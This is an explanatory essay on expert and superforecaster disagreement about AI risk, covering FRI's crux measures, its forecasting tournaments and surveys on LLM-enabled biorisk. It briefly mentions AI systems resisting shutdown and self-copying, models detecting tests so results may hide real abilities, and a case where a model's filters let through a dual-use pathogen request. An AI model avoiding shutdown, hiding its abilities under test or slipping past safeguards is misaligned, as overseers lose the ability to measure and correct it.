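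Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with another Alice, who disagrees with Bob about whether humanity will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI | 99% | 1% |
| Chance of AI catastrophe | 60% | 1% |
| Chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does not | 60% | 0.4% |

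FRI measures their disagreement by adding what Alice would gain in score by adopting Bob's forecast, if Bob is right, to what Bob would gain by adopting Alice's, if Alice is right. For forecasts *a* and *b* this works out as

(*a* − *b*) × [log₁₀(*a*/(1 − *a*)) − log₁₀(*b*/(1 − *b*))]

Alice and Bob start with a disagreement of about 1.28. It falls to zero if AGI arrives, because both would then say 60%, and rises to about 1.53 if AGI does not arrive. FRI weights the two cases by combining the pair's estimates of P(C) using the geometric mean of their odds. Alice's odds are 99 to 1 and Bob's are 1 to 99, so the combined odds are even, which gives a probability of 50%. The expected disagreement is then about 0.77, and the VOD is 1.28 − 0.77, or about 0.52 when calculated from unrounded figures. Learning whether AGI arrives should therefore remove about 40% of their disagreement.

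But neither Alice nor Bob believes the 50%. Alice is almost certain that the answer will persuade Bob, while Bob is almost certain that AGI will not arrive and that they will end up slightly further apart. The VOD is a compromise between these expectations, so it is more useful for ranking questions than for predicting how a particular pair's views will change.

As an example of a divergent crux, suppose that Carol puts the chance of a catastrophic AI-assisted attack at 20% and Dan puts it at 1%. The question is whether a panel of virologists, whom Carol trusts and Dan does not, will announce that it is no longer worried. Carol gives the announcement a 20% chance. Her estimate of an attack would fall to 8% if it happened, which means it would rise to 23% if it did not. Dan gives the announcement a 2% chance, and his estimate of an attack would stay at 1% either way. The gap between them is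 now 19 percentage points. It would shrink to 7 points with the announcement and grow to 22 without it. Their combined probability for the announcement is 6.7%, so the expected gap is 21 points, and the VOD is about −0.04. Carol would learn something from the panel, but she and Dan would probably end up disagreeing more.

### Conditional trees

These scores can rank questions but can't produce them. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to get good questions from experts. They interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, and asked each for events that would significantly change their estimate of the risk of AI-related extinction, which the study defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive at some point before 2100. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, which excluded most warning signs.

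The 10% could itself depend on an earlier event, which makes the result a tree. In a tree about misuse, one branch might begin with novices using AI to complete a difficult laboratory task by 2028. Further along that branch, the expert might ask whether suppliers of synthetic DNA had closed the gaps in their screening by 2030. Someone who expected the novices to fail might never have considered screening.

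McCaslin and colleagues turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions, which eight superforecasters rated. They then compared 13 of the questions with ten popular AI questions from two forecasting websites, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. One of the best questions was whether pathogens capable of causing extinction would become feasible.

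The comparison was a little unfair to the websites, because their users choose questions that interest them and aren't looking for clues about extinction. There were also only eight raters, all fairly sceptical about the risk. The process took a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that most future users hold shorter interviews and write only one or two questions from each.

### Where the scores can mislead

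The derived forecast, P(U | not C), is very sensitive to small changes in P(U | C) when C is likely. Suppose someone puts U at 20% and C at 90%. If they answer 21% for P(U | C), the formula gives 11% for P(U | not C). If they answer 22%, it gives 2%, and if they answer 23%, it gives a negative probability. Few people can tell 21% from 23% in a ten-minute forecast about the year 2100. FRI's data are also harder to interpret because participants revised P(U) during the project, and the same person may have different values for different questions. Asking directly for P(U | not C) would take longer but would reveal such inconsistencies.

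Another difficulty is that "if C happens" is ambiguous. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of new AI regulations. The regulations might reduce the risk, but their passage might also be a sign that AI had become alarming. A forecaster who takes everything into account could therefore report a higher risk if the regulations pass, while believing that they help. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants answered this way.

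That is a reasonable way to look for cruxes, but it can't measure *d*, the amount by which a restriction would reduce the probability of an attack. Suppose an expert expects a 5% chance of an attack if Congress makes safeguards compulsory and 3% if it does not, because Congress would act only after frightening incidents. Without the law, the risk after those incidents might have been 7%. The law would then reduce the risk by 2 percentage points, but anyone who compared the two forecasts would think it raised the risk by 2 points.

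People may also picture different events when they read the same question. For example, people might be asked what they would think if an AI resisted being shut down. A worried person may imagine it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may imagine a harmless incident that only technically counts. An exact threshold of harm helps, but *all forecasting is conditional forecasting*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that even then a fixed list of questions may leave out concepts on which one side's reasoning depends, because people who disagree often divide the world into different categories.

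Finally, a large change in belief may not change what anyone does. One sceptic in the FRI project wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy response, since both are far too high. A question that moved this person from 1% to 25% would have an enormous VOI but no effect on the policies they support. A small change in belief can also reverse a decision when an expert is near a threshold. If an expert supports a restriction only if it reduces the risk by at least 0.2 percentage points, a study that lowered their estimate of the reduction from 0.25 to 0.15 points would reverse their decision.

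## What happened when worried and sceptical experts worked together?

FRI developed its measures of cruxes after running a tournament in which experts and superforecasters argued for months and barely changed each other's minds. In 2023 it brought together a smaller group to find out why its members disagreed about AI. Both projects were about AI risk in general, but some of the more detailed questions were about misuse, and the two sides were closer on those.

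### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics or existential risk in general. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of discussion, with incentives for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. FRI's research director, Ezra Karger, gave a reason for the exercise in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He said people who debate policy on AI or biological risks assume the risks are big enough to matter but hardly ever state the probability they are starting from.

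The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Experts were also more pessimistic than superforecasters about nuclear weapons and biological risks, but Rosenberg and colleagues note that the difference was much larger for AI.

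Four months of discussion did little to change this. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were weighing the evidence impartially. They suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely about the distant future because nobody would soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. Overestimating other people's worry looks like a bias. The pattern of forecasts is weaker evidence, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it is far more capable than people would also make extreme forecasts only about the long run.

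### How the short-term forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the average probabilities they had assigned to the actual outcomes, taken from the institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are standard tests of language models.

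| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters had expected the Olympiad gold in 2035 and experts in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

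Experts expected faster technical change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air, and the experts overestimated it by more.

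Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, that nothing will change and that current trends will continue, although many of the questions were about rare events or slow-changing quantities, which suit such rules. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about long-run risk. The AI results are therefore a reason to doubt the superforecasters' sense of how fast AI is progressing. They are not a reason to adopt the experts' forecast of extinction, because someone can badly underestimate AI progress and still be right that killing everybody is hard.

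### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

Some readers blamed the tournament's results on its participants. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many of them had hardly come across the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb it. FRI designed its 2023 project partly to test this. Rosenberg and colleagues gave a full account in 2024, and a peer-reviewed version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

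All eleven sceptics had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two domain experts. The eleven worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and FRI expected each of them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended or approved them. Because FRI chose people who disagreed strongly, the gap between the groups does not show how divided experts are in general.

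The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The sceptics also had a reading list on the dangers of AI and three question sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The worried participants had no equivalent introduction to the sceptical case, so the project was a better test of whether studying the case for worry changes sceptics' minds than of the reverse.

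The sceptics' median forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. But three of the six put this down to politicians and the public beginning to take AI seriously that spring, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. One of them went from 60% to 30% partly for this reason. These three might have lowered their forecasts without speaking to any sceptics, and FRI had no comparison group to test this.

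The sceptics revised their forecasts in both directions. One doubled a forecast because most other people's were higher. Another, who had started at 0.000001%, realised on a call that there was perhaps an even chance of revising this within seven years, almost certainly upwards. Someone who expects their forecast to rise on average should already have a higher one, so this sceptic multiplied the number by ten. They later multiplied it by ten again, with "very little in the way of logic". Forecasts this small are better read as "almost certainly not" than as precise estimates.

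### Did the two sides understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement that remained. If the groups had misunderstood each other, they should have struggled to describe each other's reasoning. But when FRI asked everyone at the end of the project for the three best arguments on each side, the answers largely matched. Both groups listed the same main points for the sceptics' case: extinction would require many things to go wrong in a short time, it is very hard to kill everyone, and theoretical arguments without real examples deserve little weight. The sceptics could also explain why the worried participants thought that AI was advancing too fast for anyone to work out how to control it.

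Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against a misunderstanding in one place and strong evidence in another. "Moderate" seems right, because a person can list an opponent's arguments without seeing why the opponent finds them convincing, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. FRI also judged the match by comparing the lists, without asking people whether they recognised their own views in the other side's summaries.

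### What could bring them closer by 2030?

The two groups often expected different things to happen over the next few years, but this mattered less than one might think. The median worried participant gave an 80% chance that by 2030 the US government would require developers to test AI systems before deployment, and the median sceptic gave 10%. Yet neither would have changed their forecast of catastrophe on learning whether this happened. The same was true of five other questions, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year.

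The best convergent crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median worried participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. FRI compared every sceptic with every worried participant, and this was the question most likely to narrow the disagreement for 49 of the 121 pairs.

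The disagreement would narrow only a little for the median pair. A sceptic with the alias Blake put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.20%, and a worried participant, Yael, put it at 22.9%.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If testers find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The pair's combined probability that testers will find the abilities is about 22%, so the expected gap is about 21.7 points, only one point less than before. On FRI's logarithmic measure, the question removes 5.35% of their disagreement. (FRI gives the expected gap as 21.5 points, apparently by taking 5.35% off the original 22.7.)

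Blake's view would hardly change whether or not the abilities appeared, so the gap with Yael would shrink only if they failed to appear and Yael became less worried. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake to a positive finding, moving from 0.1% to 1%, but considered such a finding very unlikely.

This is partly arithmetic, because someone who forecasts 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that forecast above 1%. A lot could also happen in the seventy years between 2030 and 2100. And FRI examined the cruxes one at a time, so its results don't show how far people would change their forecasts if several surprising things happened together.

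For each group, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. The sceptics wanted to know whether superforecasters would become more worried. The worried group wanted to know whether at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would halve their estimates of the risk. The worried group's question had no informational value for the median sceptic and was the strongest divergent crux in the project. One sceptic, Gus, said the researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so a change in their views might not give Gus a reason to change too. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants were not simply deferring to their peers, but assumed that if people they trusted changed their minds, something important must have happened. That assumption is reasonable,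 but it doesn't help anyone design a study, because it doesn't specify what the important thing would be.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups came much closer to agreeing when FRI asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. These harms included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in the typical person's well-being to below 4 out of 10, whether caused by misuse, accidents or AI systems with harmful goals.

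| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies a 40% chance of a very bad outcome for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. (The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because each figure is a separate median.)

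Both groups also expected powerful AI by 2100, meaning AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The worried group gave it an 88% chance and the sceptics 90%. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. Sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people and that robots would improve more slowly than software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the worried group.

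The two groups' agreement about the next thousand years deserves only limited weight. Two people can give the same total for such a mixed list of outcomes while one is thinking of extinction and the other of a surveillance state, and nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over centuries. Still, the agreement suggests that many sceptics were not confident that AI would turn out well, and disagreed with the worried group mainly about how soon it might go badly. This matters for policy because people who agree that a disaster is several centuries away may still disagree about how much to sacrifice now to prevent it.

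### Different standards of evidence

Rosenberg and colleagues also suspected a deeper difference in how the groups judge evidence in general. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from what happened to other species, such as large mammals on most continents, when humans arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics applied this to the claim that AI would kill everyone, and the worried group applied it to the claim that people would survive alongside something more intelligent.

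Teshi, one of the worried participants, noticed that the two groups also calculated the risk in opposite ways. Sceptics multiplied the probabilities of the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while worried participants multiplied the probabilities of the things that would have to go right for it to survive. If there are five steps and each has an even chance, the first method gives a 3% chance of extinction and the second a 3% chance of survival. The result depends heavily on which outcome a person chooses to break into steps, and neither side could show that its choice was correct.

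Participants sometimes drew opposite conclusions from the same event. They considered how their views would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. The median worried participant gave this a 43% chance and the median sceptic 2%. If it happened, ten of the 22 participants would become more worried about catastrophe, eight would become less worried, and four would not change their minds. Both groups were divided. Some participants thought such growth would show that people can control powerful AI, while others thought it would suggest that dangerous AI was coming.

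The evidence for this deeper difference is mostly participants' comments, and Rosenberg and colleagues don't claim to know where it comes from. The difference is about how to reach a factual conclusion, not about what matters. None of the four explanations was about values, which is natural because the participants spent their time forecasting.

### Where misuse comes in

FRI's main question did include misuse. An existential catastrophe that terrorists caused with the help of AI would count if a panel agreed that it could not have happened without advances in AI after 2022. But a forecast of 20% doesn't show how much of the risk comes from terrorists and how much from AI acting on its own. At a participant's suggestion, FRI ran a separate survey that distinguished between the two.

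| Outcome by 2100 | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| People deliberately use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause great harm, without extinction, and typical well-being falls below 4 out of 10 | 2% | 4% |

The groups' forecasts differ by a factor of about 18 for extinction through misuse, and by a factor of about 800 for extinction caused intentionally by AI. The sceptics were more pessimistic about the last outcome, for which FRI's example was a global surveillance state. Misuse was a small part of the median worried participant's concern, but the median sceptic considered it the most likely of the three routes to extinction. People who are sceptical about AI risk are therefore not necessarily sceptical about misuse.

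The survey also gives an upper limit for *d*, the reduction in risk from a restriction, if extinction is the only harm that counts. A measure that completely prevented extinction through misuse would reduce the risk of extinction by 0.5 percentage points according to the median worried participant and by 0.03 according to the median sceptic. Most policies on misuse also aim to prevent much smaller attacks, for which FRI's project produced no comparable figures.

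Two of the crux questions bear on misuse. One was whether, in 2030, a panel of leading superforecasters would be at least 90% confident that a technology capable of causing human extinction would exist by 2100. This was the sceptics' second most informative question due to resolve by 2030. Their median forecast of existential catastrophe was 0.75% if the panel was that confident and 0.19% if it was not. They doubted that anyone or anything could kill everybody, so evidence that this was possible would have removed one of their main reasons not to worry. The median worried participant would have stayed at 25% either way.

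This result supports only limited conclusions. The question also counted technologies that were not biological or were created without AI, and each group had only eleven people. FRI tested the rankings by repeatedly drawing new groups of eleven from the same participants, counting some people twice and leaving others out. In many of these groups, the question was about as useful to the worried side as many of the others, so its value of zero may be due to who happened to take part.

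The other was the question about AI-assisted cyberattacks that had no value for Eve. It also had no value for the median sceptic and almost none for the median worried participant, though they put the chance of such an attack at 10% and 20% respectively. A breach that injures a hundred people is too small an event to be much evidence about whether civilisation will end.

People's answers about large disasters were also unstable. FRI asked twice about the pair of escalating disasters that were a red flag for the sceptics. When participants spent about ten minutes on the question, the worried group's median forecast of existential catastrophe after such disasters was 37%, which made them one of the group's strongest warning signs. When participants spent about an hour, the median was 17%, lower than the group's forecast if the disasters never happened, perhaps because some people expected the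 disasters to provoke a strong response. One worried participant put the chance at 90% and another at 6%.

### When a 1% risk is too high

Several sceptics disliked the names of the two groups because they considered themselves worried too. Gus wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another sceptic called the danger "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes". One participant thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy. The two groups' actual forecasts were close to these numbers. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100, and the median worried participant gave 32%.

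A restriction that removed a tenth of this risk would have a *d* of 0.1 percentage points for the sceptic and 3.2 for the worried participant. Anyone with a decision threshold below 0.1% would support it on either forecast, even though the forecasts differ by a factor of 32. The sceptics' remarks suggest that some of them had low thresholds. If so, they could have agreed with the worried group about many precautions without agreeing about the facts. This might not extend to existential catastrophe, because the median sceptic's forecast for that was only 0.12%, and removing a tenth of it would give a *d* of 0.012 percentage points.

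The survey of arguments supports the same conclusion. When the sceptics listed the best arguments for the worried side, they included the need for caution about terrible outcomes even when these are unlikely. Worried participants mentioned this much less often and mostly argued that the outcomes *were* likely. The sceptics may have been more willing to accept a precautionary argument than the worried participants realised.

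But only a few people volunteered these remarks, and it is easy to call a risk too high when nobody has mentioned the drawbacks of reducing it. FRI did not ask the 22 participants how much medical research, economic growth or openness they would give up to make AI safer, so nobody can calculate their thresholds or tell whether they would still have agreed if a proposal had required large sacrifices.

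## Which facts divide experts on AI-assisted biological attacks?

FRI's 2023 project was mainly about the end of civilisation. In July 2025 the institute published forecasts for a smaller disaster, a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

### The 2025 survey

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* describes what was then the largest survey of expert opinion on whether large language models (LLMs) could help people use biological weapons. The survey's respondents were 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks, and 27 of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

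The median expert gave a 0.3% chance of such an epidemic in 2028. FRI then described 13 things that LLMs might be able to do by early 2026, and asked for a new forecast assuming LLMs could do each one. For several of them, the median rose to 1.5%. The superforecasters' answers were similar.

FRI's term for the epidemic, "human-caused", is broader than "attack". In a later survey, FRI used it for accidental laboratory leaks as well as deliberate releases, so the 0.3% may include some risk unrelated to misuse.

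FRI also asked the experts to suppose that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to produce live influenza virus. Their median forecast was then 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed that developers kept the weights of their best models private and protected the models against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and that major economies required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

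This fall is close to an estimate of *d*, the reduction in risk from a restriction. It comes to 0.85 percentage points a year, or about nine tenths of the risk that AI had added. But it applies to a world in which AI has already made millions of people capable of producing a virus. If AI has added much less risk than that, there is much less risk for safeguards on AI models to remove.

### A condition that AI had already met

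One of the 13 conditions was that AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* says the test has 322 multiple-choice questions, written with the help of 57 virologists. Most of FRI's participants thought AI would not match the best team until after 2030. When FRI checked with SecureBio, a non-profit that helped create the test, it found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. According to *ai and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, a post on LessWrong, o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields. FRI thinks AI had probably also met a second condition, a strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

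Now that AI has passed the test, the experts can't consistently keep their old forecast, though their new one may not be 1.5%. Suppose an expert gave exactly the median answers, 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passed the test by early 2026. This expert can't have given AI more than a 20% chance of passing in time, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. If they gave it a 10% chance, their forecast without a pass would have been about 0.17%. The 0.3% was therefore an average over possible futures, and AI failed the test in most of them.

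Whether 1.5% is the right replacement depends on what kind of AI the experts imagined. A virologist who did not expect such a score until the 2030s may have imagined an AI that was far more advanced than o3 in other ways. Experts gave a slightly higher forecast if an AI scored well on the virology test (1.5%) than if half of non-experts really could produce influenza (1.25%). The difference may be noise, but it may also mean that experts took the score as a sign of other advances. Otherwise, it would be odd for them to treat a test score as more dangerous than the ability it is supposed to predict.

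A newer survey also suggests that the score changed few minds. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists some months after o3's result became public. The median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question was if anything broader, since it also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The respondents were not those in the first survey, and some may not have heard about o3, but their forecast was still far below 1.5%.

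The conditional forecasts are therefore better evidence of which abilities worried the experts than of how high the risk is now. An ability that the experts had singled out as dangerous arrived at least five years earlier than they predicted, so a government that had timed its safeguards by their forecast would have been at least five years late.

### Is the divide between experts and superforecasters?

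In FRI's 2022 tournament (the XPT), experts on biological risk and superforecasters gave different estimates of the risk from engineered pathogens, whether or not AI helped create them. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the median expert gave a 1% chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.01%. For an engineered pathogen that killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 3% for the experts and 0.8% for the superforecasters.

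Only seven of the biological-risk experts completed the final survey, compared with 73 superforecasters. FRI had recruited some of the experts through organisations that work on existential risk, and Williams and the institute accept that the group was not representative. FRI also left these questions out of the tournament's debates, because it feared that participants who wrote out their reasoning might come up with dangerous ideas, so nobody had to defend their forecasts to the other side.

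The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. Their median forecast was that no biological attacks would kill 100,000 or more people by 2050, while the superforecasters expected about 0.19 such attacks. Yet the experts thought extinction was a hundred times as likely as the superforecasters did. Perhaps the experts expected the danger to come after 2050, or from something the questions left out, such as an AI system that releases a pathogen itself. Williams also thinks one or both groups may not have connected their forecasts of the overall risk with their forecasts of how it would come about.

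The more recent surveys point to disagreement between individuals. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of the respondents put the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% (1 in 20,000) or less, and another quarter put it at 1% (1 in 100) or more.

### From intent to epidemic

A single percentage doesn't show why one person estimates the risk at 0.005% and another at 1%. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti of GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy, therefore splits the risk into a chain of separate estimates. He considers only "lone wolves", meaning up to five people acting without orders from a state or terrorist organisation, who engineer a virus that causes an epidemic. He counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills at least 10,000 people, a tenth of FRI's threshold. His total is lower than the full risk of biological misuse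 because he leaves out states, larger groups and agents that don't spread from person to person.

The table gives his central estimates. Where a cell has two figures, the second is for a hypothetical AI that gives competent help with planning and adds ten percentage points to the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. The last row is the product of the other rows.

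| | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those whom nobody would catch or stop | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Share of those who would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 → 0.06 per million | 0.01 → 0.02 per million |
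| Chance that an attack starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| **Annual chance of an epidemic** | **0.12% → 0.24%** | **0.03% → 0.69%** | **0.01% → 0.21%** |

The three groups add up to about 0.16% without this AI and 1.1% with it. Righetti ran simulations that allow for the uncertainty in each estimate, and got 0.15% and 1.05%. (He labels the third row as the share who *would* be caught, but his count of capable people is consistent with the table only if that row is the share who would not.) He puts expected deaths at 2,000 a year without the AI and 14,000 with it.

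Without AI, about three quarters of the risk comes from the small group with PhDs. With AI, about 60% comes from science and engineering graduates, few of whom could have made a virus before. The sevenfold rise therefore depends on AI helping people with little laboratory experience. If AI doubled the PhDs' success rate but helped no one else, the total risk would rise from 0.16% to 0.28%.

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the chain and entered their own numbers. Righetti had chosen the specialists for their differing views. The median reviewer put the risk at 0.1% without the AI and 0.6% with it, fairly close to his figures, but everyone had read his draft first and may have anchored on it. Individual reviewers differed much more, and on some links one reviewer's plausible range did not overlap with another's. The uncertainty within each group was far larger than the difference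 between the specialists and the superforecasters.

The reviewers were also less certain about later steps in the chain. Their typical range covered a factor of about ten for the number of people able to make a virus, a hundred for the chance of an epidemic, and a thousand for expected deaths. Righetti considers the evidence weakest on how many people would try and whether their virus would spread.

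### Would anyone try?

People who doubt that AI will make much difference often point to a lack of motive. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history is the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* cites Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, who said in early 2026 that having the skill doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use it. Many forecasters in the 2022 tournament thought biological weapons had little strategic value. Nobody can control whom a contagious disease infects, so most people who want to kill have better options.

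Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, draws a different conclusion from the rarity of attacks. He worries that many people may want to kill on an enormous scale and lack only the ability, and that one of them will eventually do it if AI makes it easy. On this view, attacks have been rare because few people have both the motive and the ability.

The historical record is compatible with both views. Batalis counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history, which she thinks is too few to tell whether a lack of knowledge is what has prevented more. Researchers also cannot run an experiment to find out how many people would start an epidemic if they could.

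An expert's view about motive affects how much other evidence can change their mind. In Righetti's model, if 10% of science and engineering graduates could make a virus and nothing else changed, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If one in a million of the capable graduates tried each year, but graduates were no more skilled than today, the figure would stay below 33,000. With both changes, it would exceed 100,000. An expert who is confident that almost nobody wants to cause an epidemic can therefore accept alarming findings about skill without becoming very worried.

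### What test scores reveal about skill

Brent and McKelvey disagree with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley mainly about whether written guidance can replace experience at the laboratory bench. The virology test seemed to offer a way to find out, because its designers chose questions they thought required such experience. Jasper Götting, who worked on the test at SecureBio, told Transformer that his team was shocked when o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists. He now suspects that people call this knowledge "tacit" because it consists of more scattered facts than anyone can remember without years of practice, though an LLM can hold them all.

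*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also reports that people with little training in biology could match or beat experts on computer-based tasks with an LLM's help. But when novices did laboratory work with models from mid-2025, the models gave them no statistically significant help.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review by Reuel, Casper, Sara Hooker and colleagues, argues that a confident answer requires both a sound theory of how AI would increase the risk of biological attacks and a robust way to test it. A test score is evidence about one step in such a theory. A sceptic can accept that o3 answers virology questions better than most virologists and still doubt that someone using it could keep a cell culture alive.

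The companies that build the models have been unsure too. In December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices to cause severe biological harm. Early in 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 under stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, while admitting that it did not know how uplift on a test translates to the real world. Newer models have since overtaken both. Experts in a discussion summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought that slow testing left a growing gap between what models can do and what people can demonstrate about them. Transformer adds that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so their answers may not reflect their real abilities.

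Most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed worried more about skilled attackers than about novices. They thought a disgruntled virologist with an AI assistant was more likely to succeed than an untrained person with the same assistant. That fits the first column of Righetti's table, where even a modest amount of help is added to a starting success rate of 20%. Tests on novices can't settle how much AI would add to an expert's chances.

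### Can defences hold?

The median expert in FRI's 2025 survey expected safeguards and screening to remove most of the risk that AI had added, assuming all major economies had these measures in place. But the US screening policy of November 2026 covers only recipients of federal life-science funding.

The models' safeguards also have gaps. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's September 2026 article *Trump-Xi Summit* describes a case in which Claude gave a user information that could have contributed to a weapon. Anthropic's filters let the request through because the research was dual-use and appeared to be about making a pathogen weaker.

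Several forecasters in the 2022 tournament thought it would be easier to create dangerous pathogens than to defend against them. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) is more hopeful and thinks there is still time to build several layers of defence before AI's abilities in this area become undeniable. David Manheim, founder of a research organisation concerned with humanity's long-term survival, told Transformer that most of what would reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI.

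An expert's view of defences matters for policy even when their forecast doesn't reveal it. Two experts might both put the annual risk at 0.4%, one because almost nobody wants to cause an epidemic, and the other because safeguards and screening will stop the people who do. Removing those measures would raise the second expert's forecast substantially but barely change the first's.

### Believing that AI helps

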